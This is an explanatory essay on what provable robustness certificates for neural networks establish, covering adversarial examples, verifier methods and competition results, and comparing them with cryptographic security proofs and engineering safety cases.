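# What a provable robustness certificate should and should not license in an AI safety case

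## What are robustness certificates, security proofs and safety cases?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that an AI model's output stays the same for every change to an input within a stated limit. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Machine-learning researchers began producing certificates in the late 2010s, after attackers had defeated most other defenses for image classifiers. By then engineers had been writing safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for decades. A developer who wants to use a learned model where a mistake could hurt someone may offer a proof about the model as a reason to trust the system that contains it. Cryptographers, who design ciphers and digital signatures, have offered security proofs as reasons for trust since the 1980s, and have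 argued for much of that time about what the proofs are worth.

A car might use a camera and an image classifier, a program that here identifies road signs. The program receives each picture as a grid of numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, so a colour picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high becomes 12,288 numbers. This classifier is a neural network. It passes the numbers through layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score for each kind of sign, and the kind with the highest score is its answer, or label. Training adjusted the network's internal numbers until its answers on labelled photographs were mostly right, so nobody had to write down what a stop sign looks like.

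### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network that classifies most pictures correctly can misclassify one after a hardly perceptible change. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the fault was not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence, so a network's confidence score is not a reliable warning.

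An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The change is often too slight to notice, but it can be visible. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier misread it as a different sign, which the researchers had chosen, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Altered signs still fooled research classifiers in the physical tests in *The Outline of Deception* (2025), though those signs were sheets of A4 paper, much smaller than real signs.

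### Threat models and distances

A sign reader can only be called "robust" against a specified attacker. A threat model states the assumptions about what that attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show the defence to be wrong.

An attacker targeting the sign reader may want any misreading, or a particular one, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars. The attacker may know every detail of the network, which researchers call the white-box setting, or may only be able to query it. Researchers usually assume the white-box setting, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system must stay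 secure even when the enemy knows its design. This is also the cautious choice, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against an ignorant one, but not necessarily the reverse. Figures from different threat models are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, notes that attack success rates are meaningful only when the attacker's powers and aims are fixed.

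The hardest part to specify is what the attacker can do. Most research on certificates sets a limit on the distance between the original picture and the altered one. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Another is the Euclidean distance, or ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These measures can rank two changes differently. Brightening all 12,288 values by 1, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, gives a largest change of 1 but a Euclidean distance of about 111. Changing only one value, by 100, gives 100 on both measures. A limit of 50 would therefore allow the first change and forbid the second under the ℓ∞ norm, but forbid both under the ℓ2 norm.

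Neither measure is well suited to stickers. A white sticker over dark paint might change a hundred values by 200 each, a distance of 200 by the first measure and 2,000 by the second. Both are far beyond the small distances that this research usually allows. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued more generally that few real attackers limit themselves to small changes. They gave the example of people who illegally stream boxing matches, who crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic detection, and whose viewers do not mind that the change is obvious.

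Carlini and colleagues concede most of this but still defend limiting attacks to small changes. They write that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. If they are right, failing a small-change test is much stronger evidence of how a model will handle realistic attacks than passing one.

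### What a certificate states

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a statement about all of them at once. For a picture x, a network f and a radius r, it has the form:

*for every x′ within distance r of x, f(x′) = f(x).*

The number r is the certified radius. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same guarantee in terms of scores, requiring the chosen label to score higher than every other label everywhere in the neighbourhood of x. Testing could not establish this case by case, because even if each of the 12,288 values can only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible pictures has more than 5,800 digits. The proof has to come from reasoning about the network's arithmetic, or from statistical sampling with a small stated chance of error.

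A certificate does not require f(x) to be correct. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate can guarantee that it will make the same mistake on every nearby picture. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that a picture an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. The certificate bounds the distance to the nearest picture that gets a different label, whether or not that label is correct.

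### Soundness and completeness

The program that looks for such proofs is called a verifier. A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true. It is complete if it also settles every case, proving the property wherever it holds and reporting a violation only where there is one. An unsound verifier misses real violations, while an incomplete one raises false alarms or gives up. Unsoundness is much worse for a safety argument because it produces a certificate for something false, whereas incompleteness only withholds a certificate from a network that has the property. Designers of verifiers mostly give up completeness because complete verification is NP-complete, as the survey *SoK* (2020) notes, so no known method is fast in every case.

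Each year researchers test their verifiers against each other on shared problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan contributed a problem set that uses three networks that read German road signs. For each network, they used three photographs and asked whether any change within a given radius, the most that any pixel value may change, could alter the label. They asked this at five radii from 1 to 15, which makes 45 questions, and verifiers had eight minutes for each.

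No tool proved robustness in any case. The best one, α,β-CROWN, found a picture that changed the label in 36 cases and left nine unresolved. You could not predict this from test accuracy, since the most accurate of the three networks classifies 96.45% of German test photographs correctly. However, the test used only nine photographs, and the networks are unusual because they restrict most of their internal numbers to plus or minus one so that they can run on cheap hardware. Across the competition's whole main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties.

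Soundness is also harder to establish than the word "proof" suggests. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools were penalized for incorrect verdicts, including the winner, which had one. The count of incorrect verdicts doesn't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. A new tool had the most, 955, and its author traced part of the problem to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

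The scoring rule creates a subtler problem, because it accepts a verdict of "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On 200 questions about small vision transformers, a tool named ACT declared all 200 proved, while α,β-CROWN declared only 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its verdicts may all have been correct, but the competition had no way to tell. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every tool to provide a proof that others can check.

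### Why people compare certificates with cryptography

A security proof in cryptography is usually a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers. Like a robustness certificate, it covers only the attacks that its threat model describes.

Both fields assume an opponent who picks the worst case. Ordinary testing samples typical cases, and even a large sample can miss a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker may go straight to the fault instead of sampling at random.

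Testing against known attacks is better but still insufficient, because the next attacker can study the defence and design a new attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven published defences. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same lesson to models that predict how their surroundings will change, arguing that evidence of robustness to random corruption cannot replace evidence of robustness to an attacker who adapts. The obvious remedy in both fields is a proof that covers all permitted attacks, but people must still decide which attacks to permit.

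### Safety cases

Safety cases developed in industries where one accident can kill many people, such as nuclear power, rail and aerospace. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British public inquiry into the disaster recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations made in 1992 required them. Operators then had to argue that their own installations were safe, whereas before they mainly had to follow prescribed rules.

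Safety cases have also failed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who compiled its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common layout of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. Practitioners add defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. The argument must either answer each defeater or openly accept it.

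| Part | What it is | For the road-sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | Tampering will not make the car misread a sign |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim | Tampering makes only small changes to the picture, and small changes do not alter the label |
| Evidence | Facts that a reviewer can check | Certificates at radius r for a set of test photographs |
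| Defeater | A reason to doubt the claim | A sticker is not a small change |

Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases relied on engineers who could specify in advance how a system should behave. A trained network has no such specification, and its developers discover much of what it does by trying it out. This partly explains the appeal of certificates, which bring back the deductive evidence that older safety cases could use, in a field where most other evidence is statistical.

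In the safety case for the whole car, though, the certificate is near the bottom. It supports the claim that no change within r alters this network's label for these photographs. The claims above that one are, in ascending order, that tampering does not fool the network, that the car responds correctly to signs, and, at the top, that the car is acceptably safe on public roads.

Attacks that fool a network may fail against a car that uses it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks, all meant to hide a sign from the car, had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, but worked every time against certain functions. One likely reason for the failures is that many commercial systems, once they detect a sign, keep it in memory until the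 car has passed it. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign must then succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attacker trying to make the car detect a false sign needs to succeed only once. A car can therefore resist one attack well and another badly with the same network and the same certificates.

Evidence licenses a claim if it entitles a careful reviewer to accept that claim. A certificate from a sound verifier licenses the lowest claim in the stack almost by definition. Which higher claims does it also license?

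## What exactly does a robustness certificate prove?

A robustness certificate covers different things depending on the method that produced it. Interval methods and exact verifiers certify the trained network itself. Randomized smoothing certifies a modified version of the network, with a small chance of error. Lipschitz methods usually need a network designed for certification from the start.

### Interval bound propagation

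A network normally turns one set of input numbers into one set of scores. Interval bound propagation instead tracks the lowest and highest values each number could take, so a single pass covers every permitted input.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5. It computes two intermediate numbers, called hidden units:

*h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)*

ReLU is a common step in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network picks its second label if the margin, h₂ − h₁, is above zero. On these inputs h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 1.5, so the margin is 1.0 and the network picks the second label.

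Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. The verifier works forward through the network:

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. In the same way, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
3. All these values are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.
4. The margin is at least the smallest h₂ minus the largest h₁, which is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6.

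Since 0.6 is above zero, the second label scores higher for every permitted change, and the verifier can issue a certificate. The true minimum margin is 0.8. When both hidden units are positive, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to 2x₂, and x₂ cannot fall below 0.4. The method's bound is 0.2 too low because it treats the hidden units as independent. It combines the smallest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the largest h₁, which needs x₁ = 1.1, but no input has both values of x₁.

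If changes of up to 0.3 are allowed, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, which ReLU turns into a range from 0 to 1.1, and x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1. The method proves only that the margin is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so it cannot rule out a change of label. But the true minimum is 0.4, so no permitted change alters the label. A missing certificate therefore does not show that a network is weak. Showing that requires finding a permitted change that alters the label.

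### Tighter bounds and exact answers

The verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem. For changes up to 0.3, it can split the range of x₁ in half at 1.0 and bound each half separately. In the lower half, h₂ is at least 0.9 and h₁ is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.1. In the upper half, h₂ is at least 1.2 and h₁ is at most 1.1, so the margin is again at least 0.1. The two halves cover every permitted input, so the verifier can now issue the certificate, using twice the computation.

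A verifier can also record each hidden unit as a linear formula in the inputs, instead of only its range. With changes up to 0.1, this gives the margin as 2x₂, and the verifier proves the full 0.8. With changes up to 0.3, x₁ − x₂ can be negative, so the graph of h₁ has a bend. The verifier replaces the bent graph with a straight line that is never below it, which loses a little precision.

| Method | Margin proved, changes up to 0.1 | Margin proved, changes up to 0.3 |
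|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Intervals, with the range of x₁ cut in half | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Linear formulas | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| True minimum | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Splitting can also make a verifier complete, meaning exact. A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula whose minimum is easy to find. In the tiny network, only h₁ is in doubt. If it is on, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is off, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.4. The true minimum is therefore 0.4.

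The number of cases doubles with every undecided unit, so 300 undecided units would give more than 10⁹⁰ cases. The competition winner α,β-CROWN combines linear formulas with splitting to rule out whole groups of cases without examining each one. It and other verifiers assume something close to exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. As Cullen and colleagues explain, methods that propagate bounds add a term to the training objective that rewards tight bounds. The resulting network may be no more robust than another, but a verifier can prove more of its robustness.

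### What exact verifiers can handle

The yearly verification competition gives the best picture of how far these methods scale. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related questions. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

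In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half the entrants vote for, so its growth from 16 to 24 benchmarks partly reflects voting. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions with a proof or a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues give results for each benchmark, and the table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five of them. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

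| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
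| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Network size alone does not determine whether a verifier can resolve a question. The transformers are the second-smallest networks in the table but have the largest share of unresolved questions, even though their designers had reduced the number of layers and replaced one operation with a simpler one. Transformers contain more kinds of curved function than ReLU networks do, and a verifier has to approximate each kind. VGGNet-16 is about 1,800 times larger than the transformers, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But for some of those properties the attacker can change only a single pixel, so this result does not show that a verifier can handle a network of this size under larger changes.

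The choice of questions also makes some benchmarks look harder than everyday use. For the transformers and the two image classifiers, the organisers of each benchmark removed pictures that a simple method could already verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran a less selective test, using α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks trained for certification, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 questions, but left 14.33% unresolved on the worst network.

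A "proved" verdict in the competition can also mean something weaker than a proof. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and declares a property proved if it finds no violation. Its author describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, and the competition did not penalize 204 of them. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A reviewer therefore needs to know which tool, and which of its methods, produced a certificate.

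How a tool was developed may be a poor guide to how well it performs. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It settled only 56 fewer regular questions than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect verdicts from it.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any network design because it only needs to run the network, whereas exact verifiers have to follow the network's arithmetic from layer to layer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put the method into its standard form in 2019, building on earlier work with weaker guarantees.

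The method turns an existing classifier f into a new one, g. To classify a picture, g makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, meaning the change to each pixel value follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. A larger σ means stronger noise.

An attacker who alters the picture slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much, whatever f does. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst case exactly. If the winning label has a share p of the vote, then after a shift of Euclidean length δ its share is still at least

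*Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)*

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a shift of 0.3 leaves the label with at least 75% of the vote. The label is safe as long as its share stays above one half. More generally, if p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share, the certified radius is

*r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))*

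If the developer knows only that the runner-up has at most the remaining votes, this simplifies to r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

This radius is for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255 it is about 163, which is enough to change one value by 163 or to brighten all 12,288 values of a small road-sign picture by about 1.5 each. The white sticker in the earlier example is at a distance of 2,000, more than twelve times this radius.

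#### The confidence level

Nobody can calculate the true vote share of a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. In the standard procedure, which *RRISE* (2026) uses as a baseline, the developer draws a fixed number of noisy copies of the picture (between 500 and 10,000 in those experiments) and counts the votes for the most common label. A statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, converts the count into a lower bound on the true share. If this bound is above one half, the picture gets a certificate. With 1,000 copies, about 930 must agree to reach a bound of 0.9.

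The bound can be wrong if, by chance, the sample overstates the true vote share by too much. Researchers commonly set the error rate at 0.001 per input, so about one in 1,000 certificates may be false. A false certificate claims more than the true vote share supports, but this does not mean an attack exists, because the formula assumes the worst possible classifier and the real one may be more robust.

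A safety case that needs many certificates to hold at once has to account for their combined chance of error. If each of 1,000 certificates has an independent 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%. A developer can demand an error rate of one in a million for each instead, which reduces the radius only slightly. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies that all agree, the largest possible radius falls from about 1.60 to 1.50.

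Larger radii, by contrast, quickly require many more copies. Even if every copy agrees, 500 copies at an error rate of 0.001 can support a radius of at most 1.10. Twenty times as many copies raise this limit only to the 1.60 above.

#### The model that the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to g, not to f. An attacker may be able to fool f with a tiny change to the same picture for which g has a certificate. A developer who certifies g but installs f in the car, perhaps because f is faster, has no guarantee.

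Running g in the car takes a lot of computation. If it used 10,000 copies per picture, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would require 300,000 runs of the network every second. Fewer copies are often enough to pick the winning label, but the vote can then differ from the one g would reach with unlimited copies. The guarantee covers only the vote with unlimited copies, so the developer also has to account for sampling error each time the car reads a sign.

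The certified radius also depends on the decision rule. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that block unsafe combinations of text and images. If such a filter blocks an input when at least 10% of its noisy copies look unsafe, rather than a majority, the radius in the example above rises from 0.64 to 1.28, because an attacker has to push the unsafe vote from 90% to below 10%. However, a filter with such a low threshold may also block more inputs that are harmless.

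Delattre and colleagues also prove that separate guarantees for image and text changes do not combine into a guarantee against both at once. If one certificate assumes the text stays fixed and the other assumes the image does, an attacker who changes both can stay within each limit without being covered by either certificate. The researchers propose a single certificate for joint changes.

#### Certified accuracy

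A large radius is worthless if the label is wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a random classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label 75% of the time. Smoothing would certify this useless classifier at every input, with a radius of about 0.34 at σ = 0.5. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with at least a given certified radius.

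Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) includes a test of ordinary Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 small photographs. About 87% received a positive radius. The share that were both classified correctly and given a radius above 0.3 was 39.1%, falling to 24.0% above 0.5 and 11.9% above 0.7. Better models score higher, but for any model, a certified accuracy figure means very little without its radius.

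### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a network's margin has a Lipschitz constant of K, then moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most K × d. The label can't change until the margin reaches zero, so the certified radius is the margin divided by K.

In the tiny network, K is 2 for Euclidean distance. The margin is 1.0, which gives a radius of 0.5. This radius is exact, because lowering x₂ from 0.5 to 0 brings the margin to zero.

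For a large network, the usual way to bound K is to multiply the constants of all the layers, but the result can be far too high. Twenty layers that each at most double a distance give a bound of about a million, even if the network never stretches the distance between real inputs by nearly that much. The tiny network avoids this problem because its first layer stretches every distance by the same factor. Large networks rarely have this property, but designers try to reproduce it with orthogonal matrices, which are tables of weights that preserve all distances.

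Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, and most models of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster method and trained models with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs, these models improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a Euclidean radius of 1. Each certificate requires only one run of the network, with no sampling and no chance of error.

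The main drawback is still that Lipschitz methods restrict a network's design, so a developer cannot expect a useful certificate for an existing network. Cullen and colleagues add that these methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii.

### One input or all inputs

Most certificates are local, so each covers only the inputs within a given radius of one input. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover a photograph of the same sign taken a second later, unless the second photograph lies within that radius.

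A global guarantee covers every input, but it cannot take the same form. Any classifier that uses more than one label has boundaries where the label changes, and two inputs on either side of a boundary can be as close as you like. The global version therefore lets the model abstain:

*for every x and x′ within distance r of each other, the model gives both the same label or abstains on at least one.*

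Lipschitz methods can supply this guarantee because the Lipschitz constant K holds for every input. The model abstains whenever its margin is too small, so a region of abstention separates inputs that receive different labels. The guarantee is useful only if the rest of the system can respond safely when the model abstains.

Exact verifiers can also prove properties over whole regions when the inputs are few and have a clear physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers can state a required response for a whole range of values. The questions in *cersyve*, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, cover every possible state of a control system with two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Nobody can write down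 the corresponding region for a camera, because that would require a formula describing every picture that contains a stop sign.

For images, developers usually certify a test set and report the share that passed. Each certificate is a proof, but applying the pass rate to future images is a statistical inference. If 66% of 10,000 test photographs pass, the true rate for similar photographs is probably within about one percentage point of that. The rate might not hold for photographs taken in a different country or in different weather.

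A system can instead compute a certificate for each picture as it arrives. If someone has already altered the picture by a distance of at most r, and its certificate has a radius of at least r, then the original lies within the certified neighbourhood and would have received the same label. The certificate therefore guarantees that tampering within r did not change the label. It does not show that the label is correct or that the attacker stayed within r.

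### What the best models achieve

Certified models are still much less accurate than models whose robustness has only been tested with attacks. Developers usually produce the attack-tested models by adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. The standard test is AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 attack-tested models with ordinary ones. The next table puts some of its figures beside the certified results that Ladner and colleagues report. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs. Each limit is the most that any pixel value can change, so 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

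| Image set and limit | Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | Best ordinary model | 99.50% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust attack-tested model | 93.60% | 75.28% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network trained for certification | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Network trained for certification | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
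| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Network trained for certification | 41.89% | – | 28.35% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 attack-tested models | 73.12% | 46.69% | – |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack-tested model classifies a larger share of images correctly under attack than the certified network does on unaltered images. The newest models in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison at this limit date from 2024, so later ones may have widened the gap. Smoothing and Lipschitz results are not in the table because they limit Euclidean distance, and converting them would severely shrink their radii.

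Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's true robust accuracy, provided the verifier is sound, since some images without a certificate may be robust anyway. Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. The attack-tested model's true robust accuracy could therefore be well below 75.28%, though there is no proof either way.

Loose bounds explain little of this network's low certified figure. α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the test images unresolved, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The low figure seems to result mainly from training the network to be easier to verify, which leaves it wrong on 43% of unaltered images.

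Attack-tested models also lose accuracy, though less. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average loss of 4 to 14 percentage points on unaltered pictures, depending on the image set and the type of attack. Papers on robust models rarely report this loss, so a buyer may not realise how much accuracy was lost.

Unresolved cases can reverse a comparison between certified models. At 2/255, Kaulen also trained a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network. The wider network is more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy is 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower one. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the wider network's pictures and 6.58% of the narrower one's. If all those pictures are robust, the wider network reaches 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. A reviewer who chose by certified accuracy would take the narrower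 network, even if the wider one is harder to attack and scored lower only because it is harder to verify.

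## What does a security proof in cryptography prove, and why is its worth disputed?

A security proof in cryptography is usually a reduction, which shows that a method for breaking the scheme could be used to solve a particular mathematical problem. If experts have tried for decades to solve that problem and failed, there is good reason to think that nobody can break the scheme either.

### The Full Domain Hash signature scheme

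A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from a particular person and that nobody has altered it. Full Domain Hash is one of the simplest signature schemes, and its security proof first appeared in *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993). The best-known version uses RSA, an operation that is easy to perform but hard to reverse.

The signer, Alice, publishes an exponent e and a number n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can raise a number to the power e, divide by n and keep the remainder. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the original number from the remainder without the primes. Alice uses the primes to calculate a secret exponent d that undoes the operation.

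In practice n has hundreds of digits, but small numbers show how the scheme works. Let n be 33, which is 3 × 11, with e = 3 and d = 7.

1. Alice applies a public hash function, which turns a message of any length into a number from 0 to 32. Suppose her message gives 5.
2. She raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. This is her signature.
3. Bob, who receives the message, cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. He hashes the message himself, also gets 5, and accepts the signature.

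"Full domain" means that the hash values cover the whole range of numbers below n. The hash also prevents an easy forgery. Without it, anyone could start with 14, cube it to get 5, and present 14 as Alice's signature on the "message" 5. Hashing means the forger must also find a message whose hash value is 5, which is infeasible when n is large.

### What counts as a forgery

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest defined forgery in the mid-1980s, and cryptographers still use their definition. The forger knows Alice's public numbers and can get her to sign messages of its choice. It succeeds if it then produces a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. Real attackers rarely get this much help, and they usually need to forge something specific, such as a payment order. A scheme that prevents forgery under this definition therefore has some margin of safety.

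An earlier scheme had shown why the definition should let attackers make requests. In 1979 Michael Rabin published the first public-key encryption scheme with a reduction, which proved that anyone who could read the encrypted messages could also factor n. *Another Look at “Provable Security”* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2004) recounts that Rivest soon noticed that the reduction was also a method of attack. The reduction turns any source of decrypted messages into a way to factor n, so an attacker who tricked Alice into decrypting a few chosen texts could work out her secret primes. Rabin's proof was correct, but it covered only attackers who could not make such requests.

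### Turning a forger into a solver

Suppose someone has a program that can forge Alice's signatures. The proof shows how to build a second program, the solver, which uses the forger to undo RSA. The solver receives n = 33, e = 3 and a target, say 7. Without Alice's secret exponent, it must find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33.

The solver runs the forger and simulates Alice. The proof uses an idealization called the random oracle model, in which the hash function is perfectly random and the forger can learn a hash value only by requesting it. This lets the solver choose the hash values.

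1. The solver guesses which message the forger will eventually forge a signature for.
2. For every other message, the solver works backwards. It picks a random number, say 4, cubes it to get 64, and gives the remainder, 31, as the hash value.
3. If the forger then requests a signature on that message, the solver returns 4. The signature is valid, because the cube of 4 leaves a remainder of 31.
4. For the message it guessed, the solver gives the target, 7, as the hash value.
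5. If the forger produces a valid signature on that message, the signature must be 28, because the cube of 28 leaves a remainder of 7. The solver has found its answer.

The forger cannot distinguish the solver from Alice, because the hash values are random and every signature is valid. If the solver guesses the wrong message, it has to start again. The more hash values the forger requests, the more attempts the solver may need, and these repeated attempts weaken the guarantee.

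Koblitz and Menezes reduce the argument to the simple observation that the signatures Alice gives out do not help a forger, because anyone can make equally good pairs of hash values and signatures by choosing the signature first.

An efficient forger would therefore provide an efficient way to undo RSA. Nobody has found such a way for ordinary computers after decades of searching, so there is probably no efficient forger either. The proof does not show that forgery is impossible, because nobody has proved that undoing RSA is hard. It does not even show that forgery is as hard as factoring n. Anyone who can factor n can undo RSA, but Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan gave evidence that undoing RSA may be easier than factoring.

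### The parts of a proof and their counterparts in a certificate

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into four components: the protocol description, the definitions, the assumptions and the proof itself. They add that cryptographers should ideally take a fifth step, interpretation, and tell users exactly what the theorem guarantees. A robustness certificate has a counterpart to each of the five.

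| Part | Full Domain Hash | Robustness certificate for a road-sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol description | How Alice makes her keys and signs, and how Bob checks | The exact model, including any added noise and voting |
| Definitions | What the forger may request, and what counts as a forgery | Which changes to the picture are allowed, and what must stay the same |
| Assumptions | Undoing RSA is hard, and the hash function behaves like a random one | The verifier has no relevant bugs and its arithmetic is accurate enough; for smoothing, the noise is random |
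| Proof | The reduction | The bounds or statistics calculated for one picture |
| Interpretation | What Bob may conclude about a signed message | What a reviewer may conclude about the car |

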